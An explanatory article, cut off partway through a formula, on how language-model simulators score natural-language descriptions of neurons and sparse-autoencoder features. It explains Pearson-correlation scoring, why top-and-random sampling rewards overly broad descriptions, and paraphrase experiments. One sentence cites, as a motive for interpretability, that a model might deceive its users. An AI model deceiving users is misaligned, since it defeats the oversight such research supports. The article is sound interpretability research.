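# How the Wording of Feature Descriptions Affects Simulation Scores

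## How a language model scores a feature description

A feature description is a short text that states what one internal unit of a neural network responds to, such as capital cities or the word "stop" after "don't". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, use language models to write millions of these descriptions and to do most of the grading. In the usual test, a model uses only the description to estimate how active the unit is at each word of a text. The more closely these estimates match the unit's recorded activity, the higher the description's score.

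Two correct descriptions of the same unit may get different scores if they are worded differently, depending on how the test works.

### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many neurons, and each neuron computes one number for the token, called its activation. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation is clearly above zero. For years, people worked out what a neuron does by hand, looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly and describing what they have in common. OpenAI announced an automated method in May 2023, arguing that hand inspection could not keep up with networks of tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and that a model's outputs alone might not show whether it relies on biased shortcuts or deceives its users.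 Even GPT-2 XL, the fairly small model on which OpenAI tried the method, has 307,200 neurons.

Neurons are awkward things to describe, though. Many are polysemantic: they fire in contexts that have nothing to do with one another, so no short phrase fits. One hypothesis, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, set out to exploit, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept over many neurons at once, as a direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, if $\phi(x)$ is the list of numbers a layer produces at token position $x$, the SAE computes

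$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(\phi(x)-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat\phi(x) = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE learns $W$, $b_e$, $b_d$ and the directions $d_i$. Training pushes $\hat\phi(x)$ towards $\phi(x)$ while keeping most of the $f_i(x)$ at zero. Cunningham and colleagues do this by minimizing the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the $f_i$. Each $i$ is one feature, $f_i(x)$ is its activation, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstructed activity.

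The difference between a neuron and an SAE direction hardly matters for scoring, because the procedure needs one number per token and both supply it. Both therefore count as features. SAEs increased the number of features to describe. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of up to 262,000 features for a single layer. Fewer than 60 of those features are active on any one token, but all of them need descriptions, and each description has to be checked.

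### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that most later work adapts. It uses three models. The subject model contains the feature. The explainer takes texts on which the feature fires and writes the description. The simulator takes the description and some new texts, and predicts the feature's activations on those texts. In the original work, GPT-2 XL was the subject and GPT-4 was both the explainer and the simulator. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran the subject model over 50,000 texts and drew the explainer's examples from the 20 that activated the neuron most, because strongly activating examples led to better descriptions than random ones.

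Cunningham and colleagues repeated the procedure on SAE features and printed their settings, which makes it easy to follow:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web text. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations. Show five of them to GPT-4 together with the numbers, and ask it what makes the feature fire.
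3. Give the resulting description to GPT-3.5, along with five other high-activation fragments and five random ones, this time without the numbers. Ask it for the activation on every token.
4. Correlate the predicted activations with the true ones.

The simulator's prediction at a token is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4 in step 3 because OpenAI's public interface returned these probabilities only for the older model.

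Step 4 uses the Pearson correlation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes it out in the form that OpenAI's released code computes, pooled over all tokens of all the texts:

$$r = \frac{\sum u_{st}\,v_{st}}{\sqrt{\sum u_{st}^2 \,\cdot\, \sum v_{st}^2}}, \qquad u_{st} = a_{st} - \mathrm{mean}(a), \quad v_{st} = \hat a_{st} - \mathrm{mean}(\hat a)$$

Here $a_{st}$ is the true activation on token $t$ of text $s$, $\hat a_{st}$ is the simulator's prediction, and $u$ and $v$ are their respective deviations from their means. The means and sums are taken over every token in the pool. The numerator grows when predictions and true activations are above their means on the same tokens. The denominator divides out the overall size of both, so doubling every prediction doesn't change the score. The score is 1 when the two have a perfect positive linear relation, 0 when they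 have no linear relation, and negative when predictions tend to fall as true activations rise.

Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the test text is "Please don't stop here because the bus stop is closed", which has ten tokens if each word counts as one. The true activations are 8 on the first "stop" and 0 everywhere else. Given the description "the word 'stop'", a simulator predicts 8 on both occurrences and 0 elsewhere. The true mean is 0.8 and the predicted mean is 1.6. The numerator is 51.2 and the denominator is 76.8, so $r$ is 0.67. Given the description "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", a competent simulator predicts 8 on the first "stop" alone, and $r$ is 1.

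Real scores are usually lower. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one SAE with their descriptions and scores. Three of them are "legal terms and court case references", which scored 0.19, a description about the letter W and words that begin with it, which scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object", which scored −0.11, worse than having no description.

Half the texts in step 3 come from the top of the feature's range and half are chosen at random. Researchers use this method, called top-and-random sampling, to save money. Cunningham and colleagues note that a purely random set of ten 64-token fragments, or 640 tokens, will probably contain no strong firing unless the feature is very common, which leaves little to correlate with. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate a typical SAE feature below 0.01 per cent. The mixture overstates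 how common firing is, and this bias matters a good deal for broad descriptions.

Published "simulation scores" do not all come from the same test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) study how stable these scores are. They define the score token by token, but the simulator prompt they print has the model give one number per text. That task is easier because the model does not have to locate where in the text the feature fires.

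The score also depends on the simulator. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which puts many ways of grading descriptions into one framework, treats the simulator's predictions as substitute labels for whether the described concept is present. If the simulator misreads a good description, the labels are wrong and the description gets a lower score. Paulo and colleagues found that, for the same features and descriptions, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator produced higher scores on average than using Llama 3.1 70B.

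OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons scored poorly, but that over 1,000 neurons had a description scoring at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for layer 10 neurons, and report that scores were lower in deeper layers and fell sharply as the subject model grew. These results are for neurons and used a 2023 explainer and simulator, so they don't show what a current model would score on an SAE feature. Chen finds that SAE papers and benchmarks still use scores from this family to compare SAEs or explainers.

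### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator must produce a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating one feature on 100 texts takes about 105,000 input tokens, and nearly five times that when the simulator produces its output token by token. They proposed several tests that take less compute, and two of them became popular.

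In *detection*, the scoring model reads the description and a batch of whole texts and labels each text as activating the feature or not. It does not have to find where in the text the feature activates. The score measures how well these labels separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. It is often balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups, where chance is 0.5.

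*Fuzzing* works on single tokens. The scoring model reads texts in which some tokens are marked, sometimes where the feature fires and sometimes elsewhere, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Detection and fuzzing each need fewer than 20,000 input tokens for 100 texts.

*Purity*, which van der Ben and colleagues take from an evaluation framework called FADE, works in the opposite direction. The scoring model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept (0, 1 or 2), and the researchers discard texts rated 1, which are doubtful. They then rank the remaining texts by the feature's true activation and compute average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the texts expressing the concept rank at the top.

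These tests measure related but different things. Of the scores that take less compute than simulation, fuzzing agrees with it most closely. Paulo and colleagues think this is because SAE features are inactive on almost all tokens, so simulating one is mostly a matter of picking the right tokens. A description that names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need can therefore do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. The same team asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. This agreement is respectable, but loose enough that a description people rate highly can still get a low score.

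### Precision and recall of a description

A single score mixes two kinds of error, and the standard way to separate them is to treat the description as a classifier. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, do this formally. They take the meaning of a description $E$ to be a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and longer phrases that refer to those years. For a feature $a$ and a collection $Q$ of test strings,

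$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\{q\in Q: q\in[\![E]\!],\ a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q\in Q: q\in[\![E]\!]\}|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\{q\in Q: q\in[\![E]\!],\ a(q)>0\}|}{|\{q\in Q: a(q)>0\}|}.$$

Precision is the share of cases covered by the description where the feature fires. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description covers.

The usual example is the "stop" feature, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used in a July 2024 post on automated descriptions. In an invented corpus, "stop" appears 1,000 times, including 70 times after "don't" and 30 after "won't", and the feature fires on exactly those 100. The broad description "the word 'stop'" has a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of only 10 per cent, because it also covers the 900 cases where the feature doesn't fire. The narrower "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 70 per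 cent, because it misses the 30 cases after "won't". Both descriptions sound sensible to someone who has seen only a few examples.

Huang and colleagues count a feature as either firing or not, while simulation predicts how strongly it fires. For SAE features, ignoring strength may lose little information. Paulo and colleagues argue that these activations are so sparse that a predictor could capture most of the variation by outputting the feature's average non-zero activation when it expects the feature to fire, and zero otherwise. Ignoring strength loses more information for neurons, which have many weak and middling activations.

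### Three ways to change the wording

When meaning is defined as a set, changes to a description fall into three kinds. A paraphrase changes the words and sentence structure but keeps the meaning. A change of specificity makes the claim wider or narrower. A change of length or format makes the text shorter or longer, or turns a sentence into another form, such as a list of examples.

| Change | Wording | What it covers |
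|---|---|---|
| None | the word "stop" right after "don't" or "won't" | the original set |
| Paraphrase | "stop" when "don't" or "won't" comes directly before it | the same set |
| Wider | the word "stop" | every "stop", including bus stops |
| Narrower | "stop" right after "don't" | the set without "won't stop" |
| Shorter | negated "stop" | the set plus "never stop" and "can't stop" |
| Longer | the original, plus "often in encouragement" | the same set on a strict reading, with a hint about context |

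An ideal simulator's predictions would depend on the description only through its meaning. A paraphrase leaves the meaning $[\![E]\!]$ unchanged, so it would also leave every prediction $\hat a_{st}$ and the score $r$ unchanged. If a real simulator's score changes under a true paraphrase, the change comes from how the simulator reads the description, or from chance if it samples its answers, and gives no information about the feature.

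Changing how specific a description is changes the set it picks out, so the predictions should change too, and an unchanged score would often indicate a problem. Whether the score should rise or fall depends on whether the new set is closer to the feature's real firings, and also on the test texts. In the bus-stop sentence above, for example, the narrower wording scores a perfect 1 because "won't stop" never comes up.

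Length is harder to classify because shortening a description may or may not change its meaning. In principle, a description can lose half its words and keep its meaning, and an ideal simulator would treat it as a paraphrase. In practice, short descriptions drop conditions and long ones add examples and hints, as in the last two rows of the table. The experiments make length and content even harder to separate. In Van der Ben and colleagues' short condition, for example, the explainer must answer in at most ten words instead of the usual one or two sentences. It writes a new description from the example texts instead of trimming the old one, so the content can change along with the length, and the score could then change even with an ideal simulator.

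A paraphrase can unintentionally change a description's meaning. Huang and colleagues point out that English speakers disagree about whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003. Someone who rewrites the phrase as "from 2000 to 2003" may intend only to paraphrase it but change which years it includes. Small score changes under paraphrase may therefore reflect a change in meaning as well as wording.

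### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers use the word "faithful" in two senses when they say they want faithful descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a system for describing polysemantic neurons, measures faithfulness as the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out texts, so a description is faithful if it predicts when the feature fires. Huang and colleagues set a stronger standard, which also requires the description to be true of what the model does with the feature. They distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses.

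To test whether a neuron described as "years" fires on years, one can compare its activations on strings that mention years and strings that don't. To test whether the model uses the neuron to represent the year, Huang and colleagues give the model a prompt it completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is", and replace the neuron's activation with the one it had when the prompt named a different year. If the model does use the neuron this way, its answer should change to the year after the one in the other prompt.

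A description can predict when a neuron fires without explaining what the firing does. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a neuron that fires on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. The description "full stops" predicts the firing perfectly in both cases and would get the same simulation score. In the SAE equations, $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation and $d_i$ is the direction the feature writes into the network. The score compares predictions with $f_i(x)$ and does not use $d_i$. Zhang and Wang therefore treat a clear firing pattern as necessary but not sufficient for using a feature in causal work, which also depends on what later layers do with the feature.

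Some features are easy to describe both by the text that activates them and by their effect on the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates on apostrophes, and when they removed it, the prediction that dropped most was "s" as the next token, as in "let's". Other features have a simple effect but no simple description of the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues describe one in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, that makes the model produce words related to reputation when it is active. Its detection score was 0.6, not far above chance. Bills and colleagues had proposed a score based on effects, called ablation scoring, which replaces the real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. It took a lot of computation, and they mostly used the correlation.

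## What the arithmetic of the score rewards

A simulator uses a description to predict one number per token, and the score compares these predictions with the true activations. A new wording can therefore change the score only by changing the predictions, and some changes in the predictions don't affect a Pearson correlation.

### Changes that cancel out

Suppose a new wording makes the simulator bolder, so that every prediction doubles, or more cautious, so that every prediction drops by one. The score stays the same in both cases. Chen gives the general rule, which holds for any positive number $\alpha$ and any number $\beta$:

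$$r(a,\ \alpha\hat a+\beta) = r(a,\hat a).$$

Adding $\beta$ to every prediction also adds $\beta$ to their mean, so the deviations from the mean don't change. Multiplying every prediction by $\alpha$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator of $r$ by the same factor.

In the bus-stop sentence from the previous section, a simulator earned a score of 1 by predicting 8 on the first "stop" and 0 on the other nine words. Predicting 2 and 0, or 9 and 7, would earn the same score. Words such as "strongly", "faintly" or "sometimes" therefore don't affect the score if they only move the simulator's predictions up or down together. A description can also be quite wrong about how strongly a feature fires without lowering the score.

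Comments in OpenAI's released scoring code (*neuron-explainer/neuron_explainer/explanations/explanations.py*) describe the simulator's 0-to-10 scale as arbitrary and caution against reading it as a neuron's activation. The code returns the correlation by default, but the same file also has a field for a score that depends on the level of the predictions. That score is one minus the ratio of the average absolute error to the average absolute activation. In the bus-stop sentence, a simulator that predicts 4 instead of 8 on the first "stop" would get 0.5 on that score and still get 1 on the correlation. OpenAI also had a calibration step that converts predictions into the neuron's units, but Chen notes that this step leaves the correlation unchanged whenever the fitted slope is positive.

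The factor and the shift cancel only if they are the same for every token in every text. OpenAI pools the tokens of all texts before correlating, so a wording that raises every prediction in legal texts but not in recipes changes the score, because part of a pooled correlation comes from differences between texts. Stretching the scale unevenly also changes the score, even when the tokens stay in the same order. In Chen's example, the true activations and the predictions are both 0, 1 and 2, so the correlation is 1. Squaring the predictions gives 0, 1 and 4, which lowers the correlation to 0.961. A scale capped at 10 can cause this distortion, because a bolder wording can double a prediction of 3 but can only raise an 8 to 10.

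Wording has a larger effect when it changes the simulator's predictions for some tokens relative to others. The description "the word 'stop'" scored 0.67 on the bus-stop sentence because the simulator predicted 8 on both occurrences. Adding a phrase that begins with "especially" can raise or lower that score, depending on the context it names. If the description adds "especially after 'don't'" and the simulator then predicts 8 on the first "stop" and 4 on the second, the score rises to 0.88. If it instead adds "especially in 'bus stop'" and the simulator predicts 4 on the first and 8 on the second, the score falls to 0.36.

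When a simulator uses only two values, a high one for tokens where it predicts the feature will fire and a low one for the rest, its confidence does not affect the score. Any change that keeps the high value above the low one only rescales and shifts the predictions, so the score depends only on which tokens get the high value. SAE features are close to this case because they are inactive on nearly all tokens.

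The score is undefined when every prediction is the same, because the denominator of $r$ is then zero, and OpenAI's code returns no score. This can happen when a description is so narrow that nothing in the test texts matches it, or so broad that it covers every token. Researchers who drop such features from an average usually report a higher figure than those who count them as zero.

### A worked example with 1,000 items

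In a hypothetical example, a feature fires on 10 of 1,000 items, which could be tokens or whole texts. A broad description covers 20 items, including all 10 on which the feature fires, so it has perfect recall and 50 per cent precision. A narrow description covers 5 items, and the feature fires on all of them, so it has perfect precision and 50 per cent recall.

When both lists contain only zeros and ones, the Pearson correlation reduces to a formula with four counts. Let $A$ be the number of true positives, the items that the description covers and on which the feature fires. $B$ counts the false positives, covered items on which it doesn't fire; $C$ counts the false negatives, firings that the description misses; and $D$ counts the true negatives, which are all the rest. Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, writes the correlation as

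$$r = \frac{AD - BC}{\sqrt{(A+B)(A+C)(B+D)(C+D)}}.$$

The broad description scores $9800/\sqrt{20\cdot 10\cdot 990\cdot 980}$, or 0.70, and the narrow one scores $4950/\sqrt{5\cdot 10\cdot 990\cdot 995}$, or 0.71. A description that covers twice as many items as it should therefore scores almost the same as one that covers half as many as it should.

Crall proves a result that explains the near-tie. If the true negatives keep growing while the other three counts stay fixed, the correlation approaches

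$$\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}.$$

The proof divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $D$, and every term that still contains $D$ then goes to zero. Ecologists had already noted the same limit when comparing where two species live. Crall adds a full proof and a computer-checked version. In the example, the rule gives $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.707, for both descriptions.

By the same rule, when a rare feature is scored on a complete set of items, a new wording raises the score if it raises the product of precision and recall. In the invented corpus with 1,000 uses of "stop", the description "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, so on a large corpus it would score about 0.32. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" misses 30 firings, which lowers its recall to 0.7, but its precision is 1, so it would score about 0.84.

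A set built by top-and-random sampling might contain the 10 firing items and 10 others drawn at random from the remaining 990. The narrow description's score falls to 0.58 on this set, because it misses half of the firing items and the set includes all of them. The broad description wrongly covers 10 of the 990 non-firing items, but a random draw of 10 will include none of those about 90 per cent of the time, and the description then scores a perfect 1.

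| Score | Broad description | Narrow description |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on all 1,000 items | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Correlation on 10 firing items and 10 random others | 1.00 in about 90% of draws | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy on all 1,000 items | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Even when the random items include a mistake, the penalty is small. With $f$ false positives among the ten random items, the broad description scores $\sqrt{(10-f)/(10+f)}$, which is 0.90 for one mistake and 0.82 for two. It would take five to lower the score to that of the narrow description. A far worse description, one that covers the 10 firing items and 99 others, is wrong about 91 per cent of the items it covers. It scores 0.29 on the full set but would score around 0.9 on the mixed set, where it would have one false positive on average.

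The last row of the table shows balanced accuracy, a common metric for detection and fuzzing. The broad description gives correct predictions for all 10 firing items and about 980 of the 990 others, so it scores 0.99. The narrow one gives correct predictions for 5 of the 10 firing items and all 990 others, so it scores 0.75. Testing on more items does not make the broad description's mistakes count for more, because the non-firing items always make up half the score, and 10 mistakes among 990 barely change that half.

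Simulation scores use every token of each text, so their pools contain many more non-firing tokens than this 20-item set. The extra tokens lower the scores of some broad descriptions but not others. The ten fragments in Cunningham and colleagues' procedure, for example, contain 640 tokens. A description such as "verbs" would produce dozens of false alarms among them and score badly. But suppose a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and its description also covers nine other tokens in every 10,000. Its precision is 10 per cent, and on the whole corpus it would score about 0.32. If its false alarms are spread evenly, the 640 tokens will contain none in about 56 per cent of draws. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because words recur within a text. A fragment in which someone says "don't stop" may well contain another "stop".

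Top-and-random sampling favours wordings that are too broad, as long as what they cover is rare. Dropping a condition from a description, such as shortening "'stop' after 'don't'" to "stop", often makes it too broad in this way.

### Tests with missing and extra labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turn these two errors into tests of the scoring formula. They start with a neuron, a concept that fits it, and labels marking which items contain the concept. In the *missing labels test*, they delete each positive label with a probability of one half to represent a description that is too specific, like "black cat" for a neuron that fires on all cats. In the *extra labels test*, they add positive labels to random items until there are about twice as many, to represent a description that is too general, like "animals" for a neuron that fires on dogs.

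A sound metric should give the altered labels a lower score than the originals. The team rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if that share was above 90 per cent in every test.

The team tested 18 metrics on real neurons in eight settings. Six used image models: an output layer and a hidden layer for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), the same two kinds of layer for pictures of places, and two sets of units trained to recognize features of birds, such as wing colour. The other two used the output units of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL that predict the 500 most common tokens. The team also simulated ideal neurons, whose activations match a concept perfectly, at five firing rates from about one item in two to one in 10,000. For top-and-random sampling, they took 25 items from the 0.2 per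 cent that activated the neuron most and 25 at random.

The table gives the share of cases in which the score correctly fell. AUC is the chance that a firing item gets a higher prediction than a non-firing one, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| Metric | Missing labels, real neurons | Missing labels, ideal neurons | Extra labels, real neurons | Extra labels, ideal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
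| Correlation, uniform sampling | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 100% | 60.3% | 43.6% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 98.7% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 100% | 59.2% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 100% | 53.7% | 60% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 0% | 99.8% | 100% |

Pearson correlation passes with uniform sampling but fails with top-and-random sampling, so the problem is how the items are chosen, not the formula. Recall cannot fall when labels are added, and precision stays the same on average when labels are removed at random. AUC and balanced accuracy are biased in the same direction as recall. The only metrics that clearly passed were correlation with uniform sampling, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

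The average of 43.6 per cent for ideal neurons hides a steep slope. What matters is how rare the feature is:

| Share of items on which the neuron fires | Top-and-random score fell after labels doubled | Chance that 25 random items include an extra label |
|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 93% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.25% |

The right-hand column is calculated as $1-(1-\gamma)^{25}$ for a firing rate of $\gamma$, and it matches the measured rates closely. An ideal neuron's most active items already carry the label, so the top half of the sample has no effect here, and the result depends only on whether any of the 25 random items carries an extra label. Typical SAE features fire in less than 0.01 per cent of contexts, so they belong at or below the bottom row. With uniform sampling, the score fell in every case at all five rates.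 For rare neurons it fell by about 0.146 on the rescaled metric, or 0.29 in ordinary units of correlation, which is the drop from 1 to $\sqrt{0.5}$ expected from Crall's limit.

The average of 60.3 per cent on real neurons is also misleading, because the two bird settings pull it up. After the labels had doubled, the top-and-random score fell in 93 and 94 per cent of cases in those settings, but in only 45 to 51 per cent in the other six, which is about what chance would give. The team attributes this gap to rarity, since each bird concept appears in at least 5 per cent of the pictures, while an ImageNet class appears in 0.1 per cent. In the two GPT-2 settings, the top-and-random score fell in only 48 and 51 per cent of cases with extra labels, and in only 69 and 75 per cent with missing ones. With uniform sampling, the lowest of the four corresponding figures was 97 per cent.

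To check whether doubling the labels was too small a change to be a useful test, the team repeated the tests on the ImageNet output layer with other amounts. Adding a third more labels lowered the top-and-random score in 44 per cent of cases, doubling them in 45 per cent and tripling them in 48 per cent. Removing a quarter of the labels lowered it in 91 per cent. A description that covered three times as much as it should would therefore lower the score only about half the time, far less often than one that missed a quarter of what it should cover.

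A more serious objection is that when real descriptions are too broad, they add related things rather than random ones. Someone who describes a spaniel neuron as "dogs" adds other dogs, not unrelated objects. The team tested this by replacing each ImageNet class with its smallest parent class in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Correlation with uniform sampling still passed, with the score dropping in 99.6 per cent of cases. That share rose from 47 to 70 per cent for top-and-random sampling, and from 17 to 52 per cent for AUC. The team calls the results essentially identical to those with random labels, and the same metrics do pass and fail. But the rise for top-and-random sampling is large, and it suggests that the random version overstates the problem for descriptions broadened to related concepts.

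A likely reason is that the top half of the sample comes from the most active 0.2 per cent of images, while a class makes up only 0.1 per cent. At least half of that pool must then show something else, and much of it is probably close relatives of the class, such as other breeds of dog. A parent class wrongly labels those images, so its errors can appear in the sample, whereas random extra labels almost never fall on them. A broad feature description is therefore safest when the texts it wrongly covers look nothing like those on which the feature fires most.

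The reverse check gave similar results when it used the largest subclass instead of a random half of the labels. The top-and-random score fell in 99 per cent of cases, and the uniform score fell in all of them.

### Ranking the right concept first

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, because a metric could pass them and still score a wrong description above a right one. The same study therefore ran a second kind of test on neurons whose function is known, such as the output unit that an image model uses for "lizard". The team scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate concept and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. Their measure, *meta-AUPRC*, is the area under the precision-recall curve, taken over all pairings. It is 1 if every correct pairing outscores every incorrect one, and close to 0 for random guessing.

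Correlation with uniform sampling had the highest average score of all the metrics across ten settings, at 0.877. With top-and-random sampling, its average was 0.661, slightly below recall at 0.672. In the GPT-2 settings, correlation scored 0.992 and 0.999 with uniform sampling, and 0.671 and 0.770 with top-and-random sampling.

Two of the ImageNet settings show how adding broader alternatives affects the scores. When the candidates were 1,000 separate classes, such as individual breeds, both versions of the correlation were almost perfect, at 0.999 or better. The team then added 400 parent classes, along with units for them, so that each concept had to compete with wider and narrower ones. Uniform correlation fell to 0.940, top-and-random correlation to 0.437, and recall to 0.083. Top-and-random scoring worked well when the wrong answers were about something else, but not when they were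 broader or narrower versions of the right one. Most rewordings of a single description are alternatives of this broader or narrower kind.

The test also distinguishes correlation from cosine similarity, which came second at 0.867. It uses the same products as correlation but does not subtract the means first. When the team added 1 to every activation of the units in one of the bird models, cosine similarity's meta-AUPRC fell from 0.90 to 0.04. The correlation did not change, because adding a constant to the activations or the predictions does not affect it. The average level of a hidden neuron has no functional importance, since the next layer can absorb it, and the team counts this as a reason to prefer correlation.

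These rankings are weaker evidence than the tests with altered labels. The ranked units have known functions because they sit at a model's output or because someone trained them on a named concept, and the team warns that hidden neurons may behave differently. The failure on extra labels is stronger evidence because it follows from the arithmetic of rare features and doesn't depend on the model or the data.

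Labels matter as much as formulas. In three of the ten settings, the labels were estimates, as a simulator's predictions are. They came from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption fits a picture. For the 1,400 ImageNet classes and parent classes, replacing human labels with SigLIP's estimates lowered uniform correlation from 0.940 to 0.703.

### Why not sample uniformly?

Uniform sampling is the obvious remedy, but a small uniform sample often contains no trace of a rare concept. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, faced this when they paid people to label images. Labelling an entire dataset for a single description would have cost about 600 dollars. Their solution was to keep oversampling the informative items and then correct for it. If $p_i$ is the chance of drawing item $i$ under uniform sampling and $q_i$ is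 the chance under the method actually used, the item gets the weight $w_i = p_i/q_i$. For a sample of $n$ items, the estimate is

$$\hat r = \frac{w_1 z_1 k_1 + \dots + w_n z_n k_n}{n}.$$

Here $z_i$ and $k_i$ are the activation and the concept label of item $i$, each standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An item that the method draws ten times too often gets a tenth of the weight. With a large enough sample, the estimate then approximates the correlation on the full dataset, without the bias towards broad descriptions.

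The 1,000-item example shows why that condition matters. Weighting would make each of the ten random non-firing items count as 99. About 90 per cent of draws still contain no false positive, so the weights change nothing and the broad description still scores 1. Most of the other draws contain one false positive, which counts as 99 and lowers the score to 0.29. Hardly any draw gives a score near the true value of 0.70.

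The items therefore have to be chosen better as well. Oikarinen and colleagues used SigLIP to guess where the concept appears, then favoured images likely to contribute a lot to the correlation, given this guess and the neuron's activation. This method reached the same error as uniform sampling with about 30 times fewer labels. Sampling by the square of the activation, with no guess about the concept, was less efficient but still clearly better than uniform sampling. These results come from image models, and a simulator that reads text would need a substitute for SigLIP that takes little compute, perhaps a search of the text for words from the description.

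Besides its lower cost, top-and-random sampling has one advantage, which is that careless labelling lowers the score less. The paid workers mislabelled about 13 per cent of images. Suppose a simulator with the same error rate is given a perfect description of the feature in the 1,000-item example. On the full set, it would produce about 129 false positives and 9 true ones, and the score would be about 0.21. On the set of 20, the score would be about 0.74. Even if the simulator were right about every firing and wrong about only one in a hundred of the other items, a perfect description would score 0.70 on the full set, the same as the broad description. On a fair sample, a low score can come from the simulator's mistakes or the description's, and the score alone doesn't show which.

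### Altered labels and reworded texts

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* attributes the low F1 scores that Huang and colleagues found among neurons with very high-scoring descriptions to top-and-random sampling's similarity to recall. That makes the arithmetic relevant to real descriptions, but the paper's tests altered labels rather than wording. No simulator read a description and a broader or narrower version of it, then predicted activations from each. The results show how the score changes when the set of covered items doubles or halves, but not how often a change of wording doubles or halves the set a simulator takes the description to cover. A simulator may treat "stop" and "negated 'stop'" as nearly the same, or may change its predictions when only the phrasing has changed. Measuring this requires a model to score the same description in several wordings, as van der Ben and colleagues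 did.

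## Experiments that paraphrase a description and score it again

Van der Ben and colleagues appear to have run the only published experiment in which a model rewords feature descriptions while trying to keep their meaning, then scores every version. In simulation scoring, features that scored well with one wording mostly scored well with the others, but individual scores typically changed by about 0.12. The scores are therefore better for comparing features than for choosing between two wordings for the same feature.

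### How the experiment worked

The team took features from two language models: Pythia-160M, a small open model built for research, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times larger. They used an existing SAE with 16,384 features for one layer of Pythia, and trained one with 65,536 features for a layer of Apertus. They picked features at random and kept those that fired in the test texts, which left 267 for Pythia and 256 for Apertus. Every feature then went through the same steps:

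1. Run the subject model over 10,000 texts of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a large mixed collection of writing, and find the ten texts that activate the feature most.
2. Show these texts to Gemini Flash, one of Google's smaller models, and ask for a description in one or two sentences.
3. Ask Gemini Flash for three paraphrases. The prompt tells it to vary only the vocabulary and sentence structure and to keep exactly the same meaning.
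4. Have Gemini Flash score the original and the three paraphrases on the same texts, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

The texts and the true activations stay the same, so only the description's wording or randomness in the scoring model's answers can change a feature's score. For detection, the ten positive texts are the ones that activate the feature most, and the explainer has already seen them, although the team describes the scoring texts as held out. This probably raises the scores of all four versions by a similar amount and so has little effect on the comparison.

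### Measuring whether scores repeat

The team's main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

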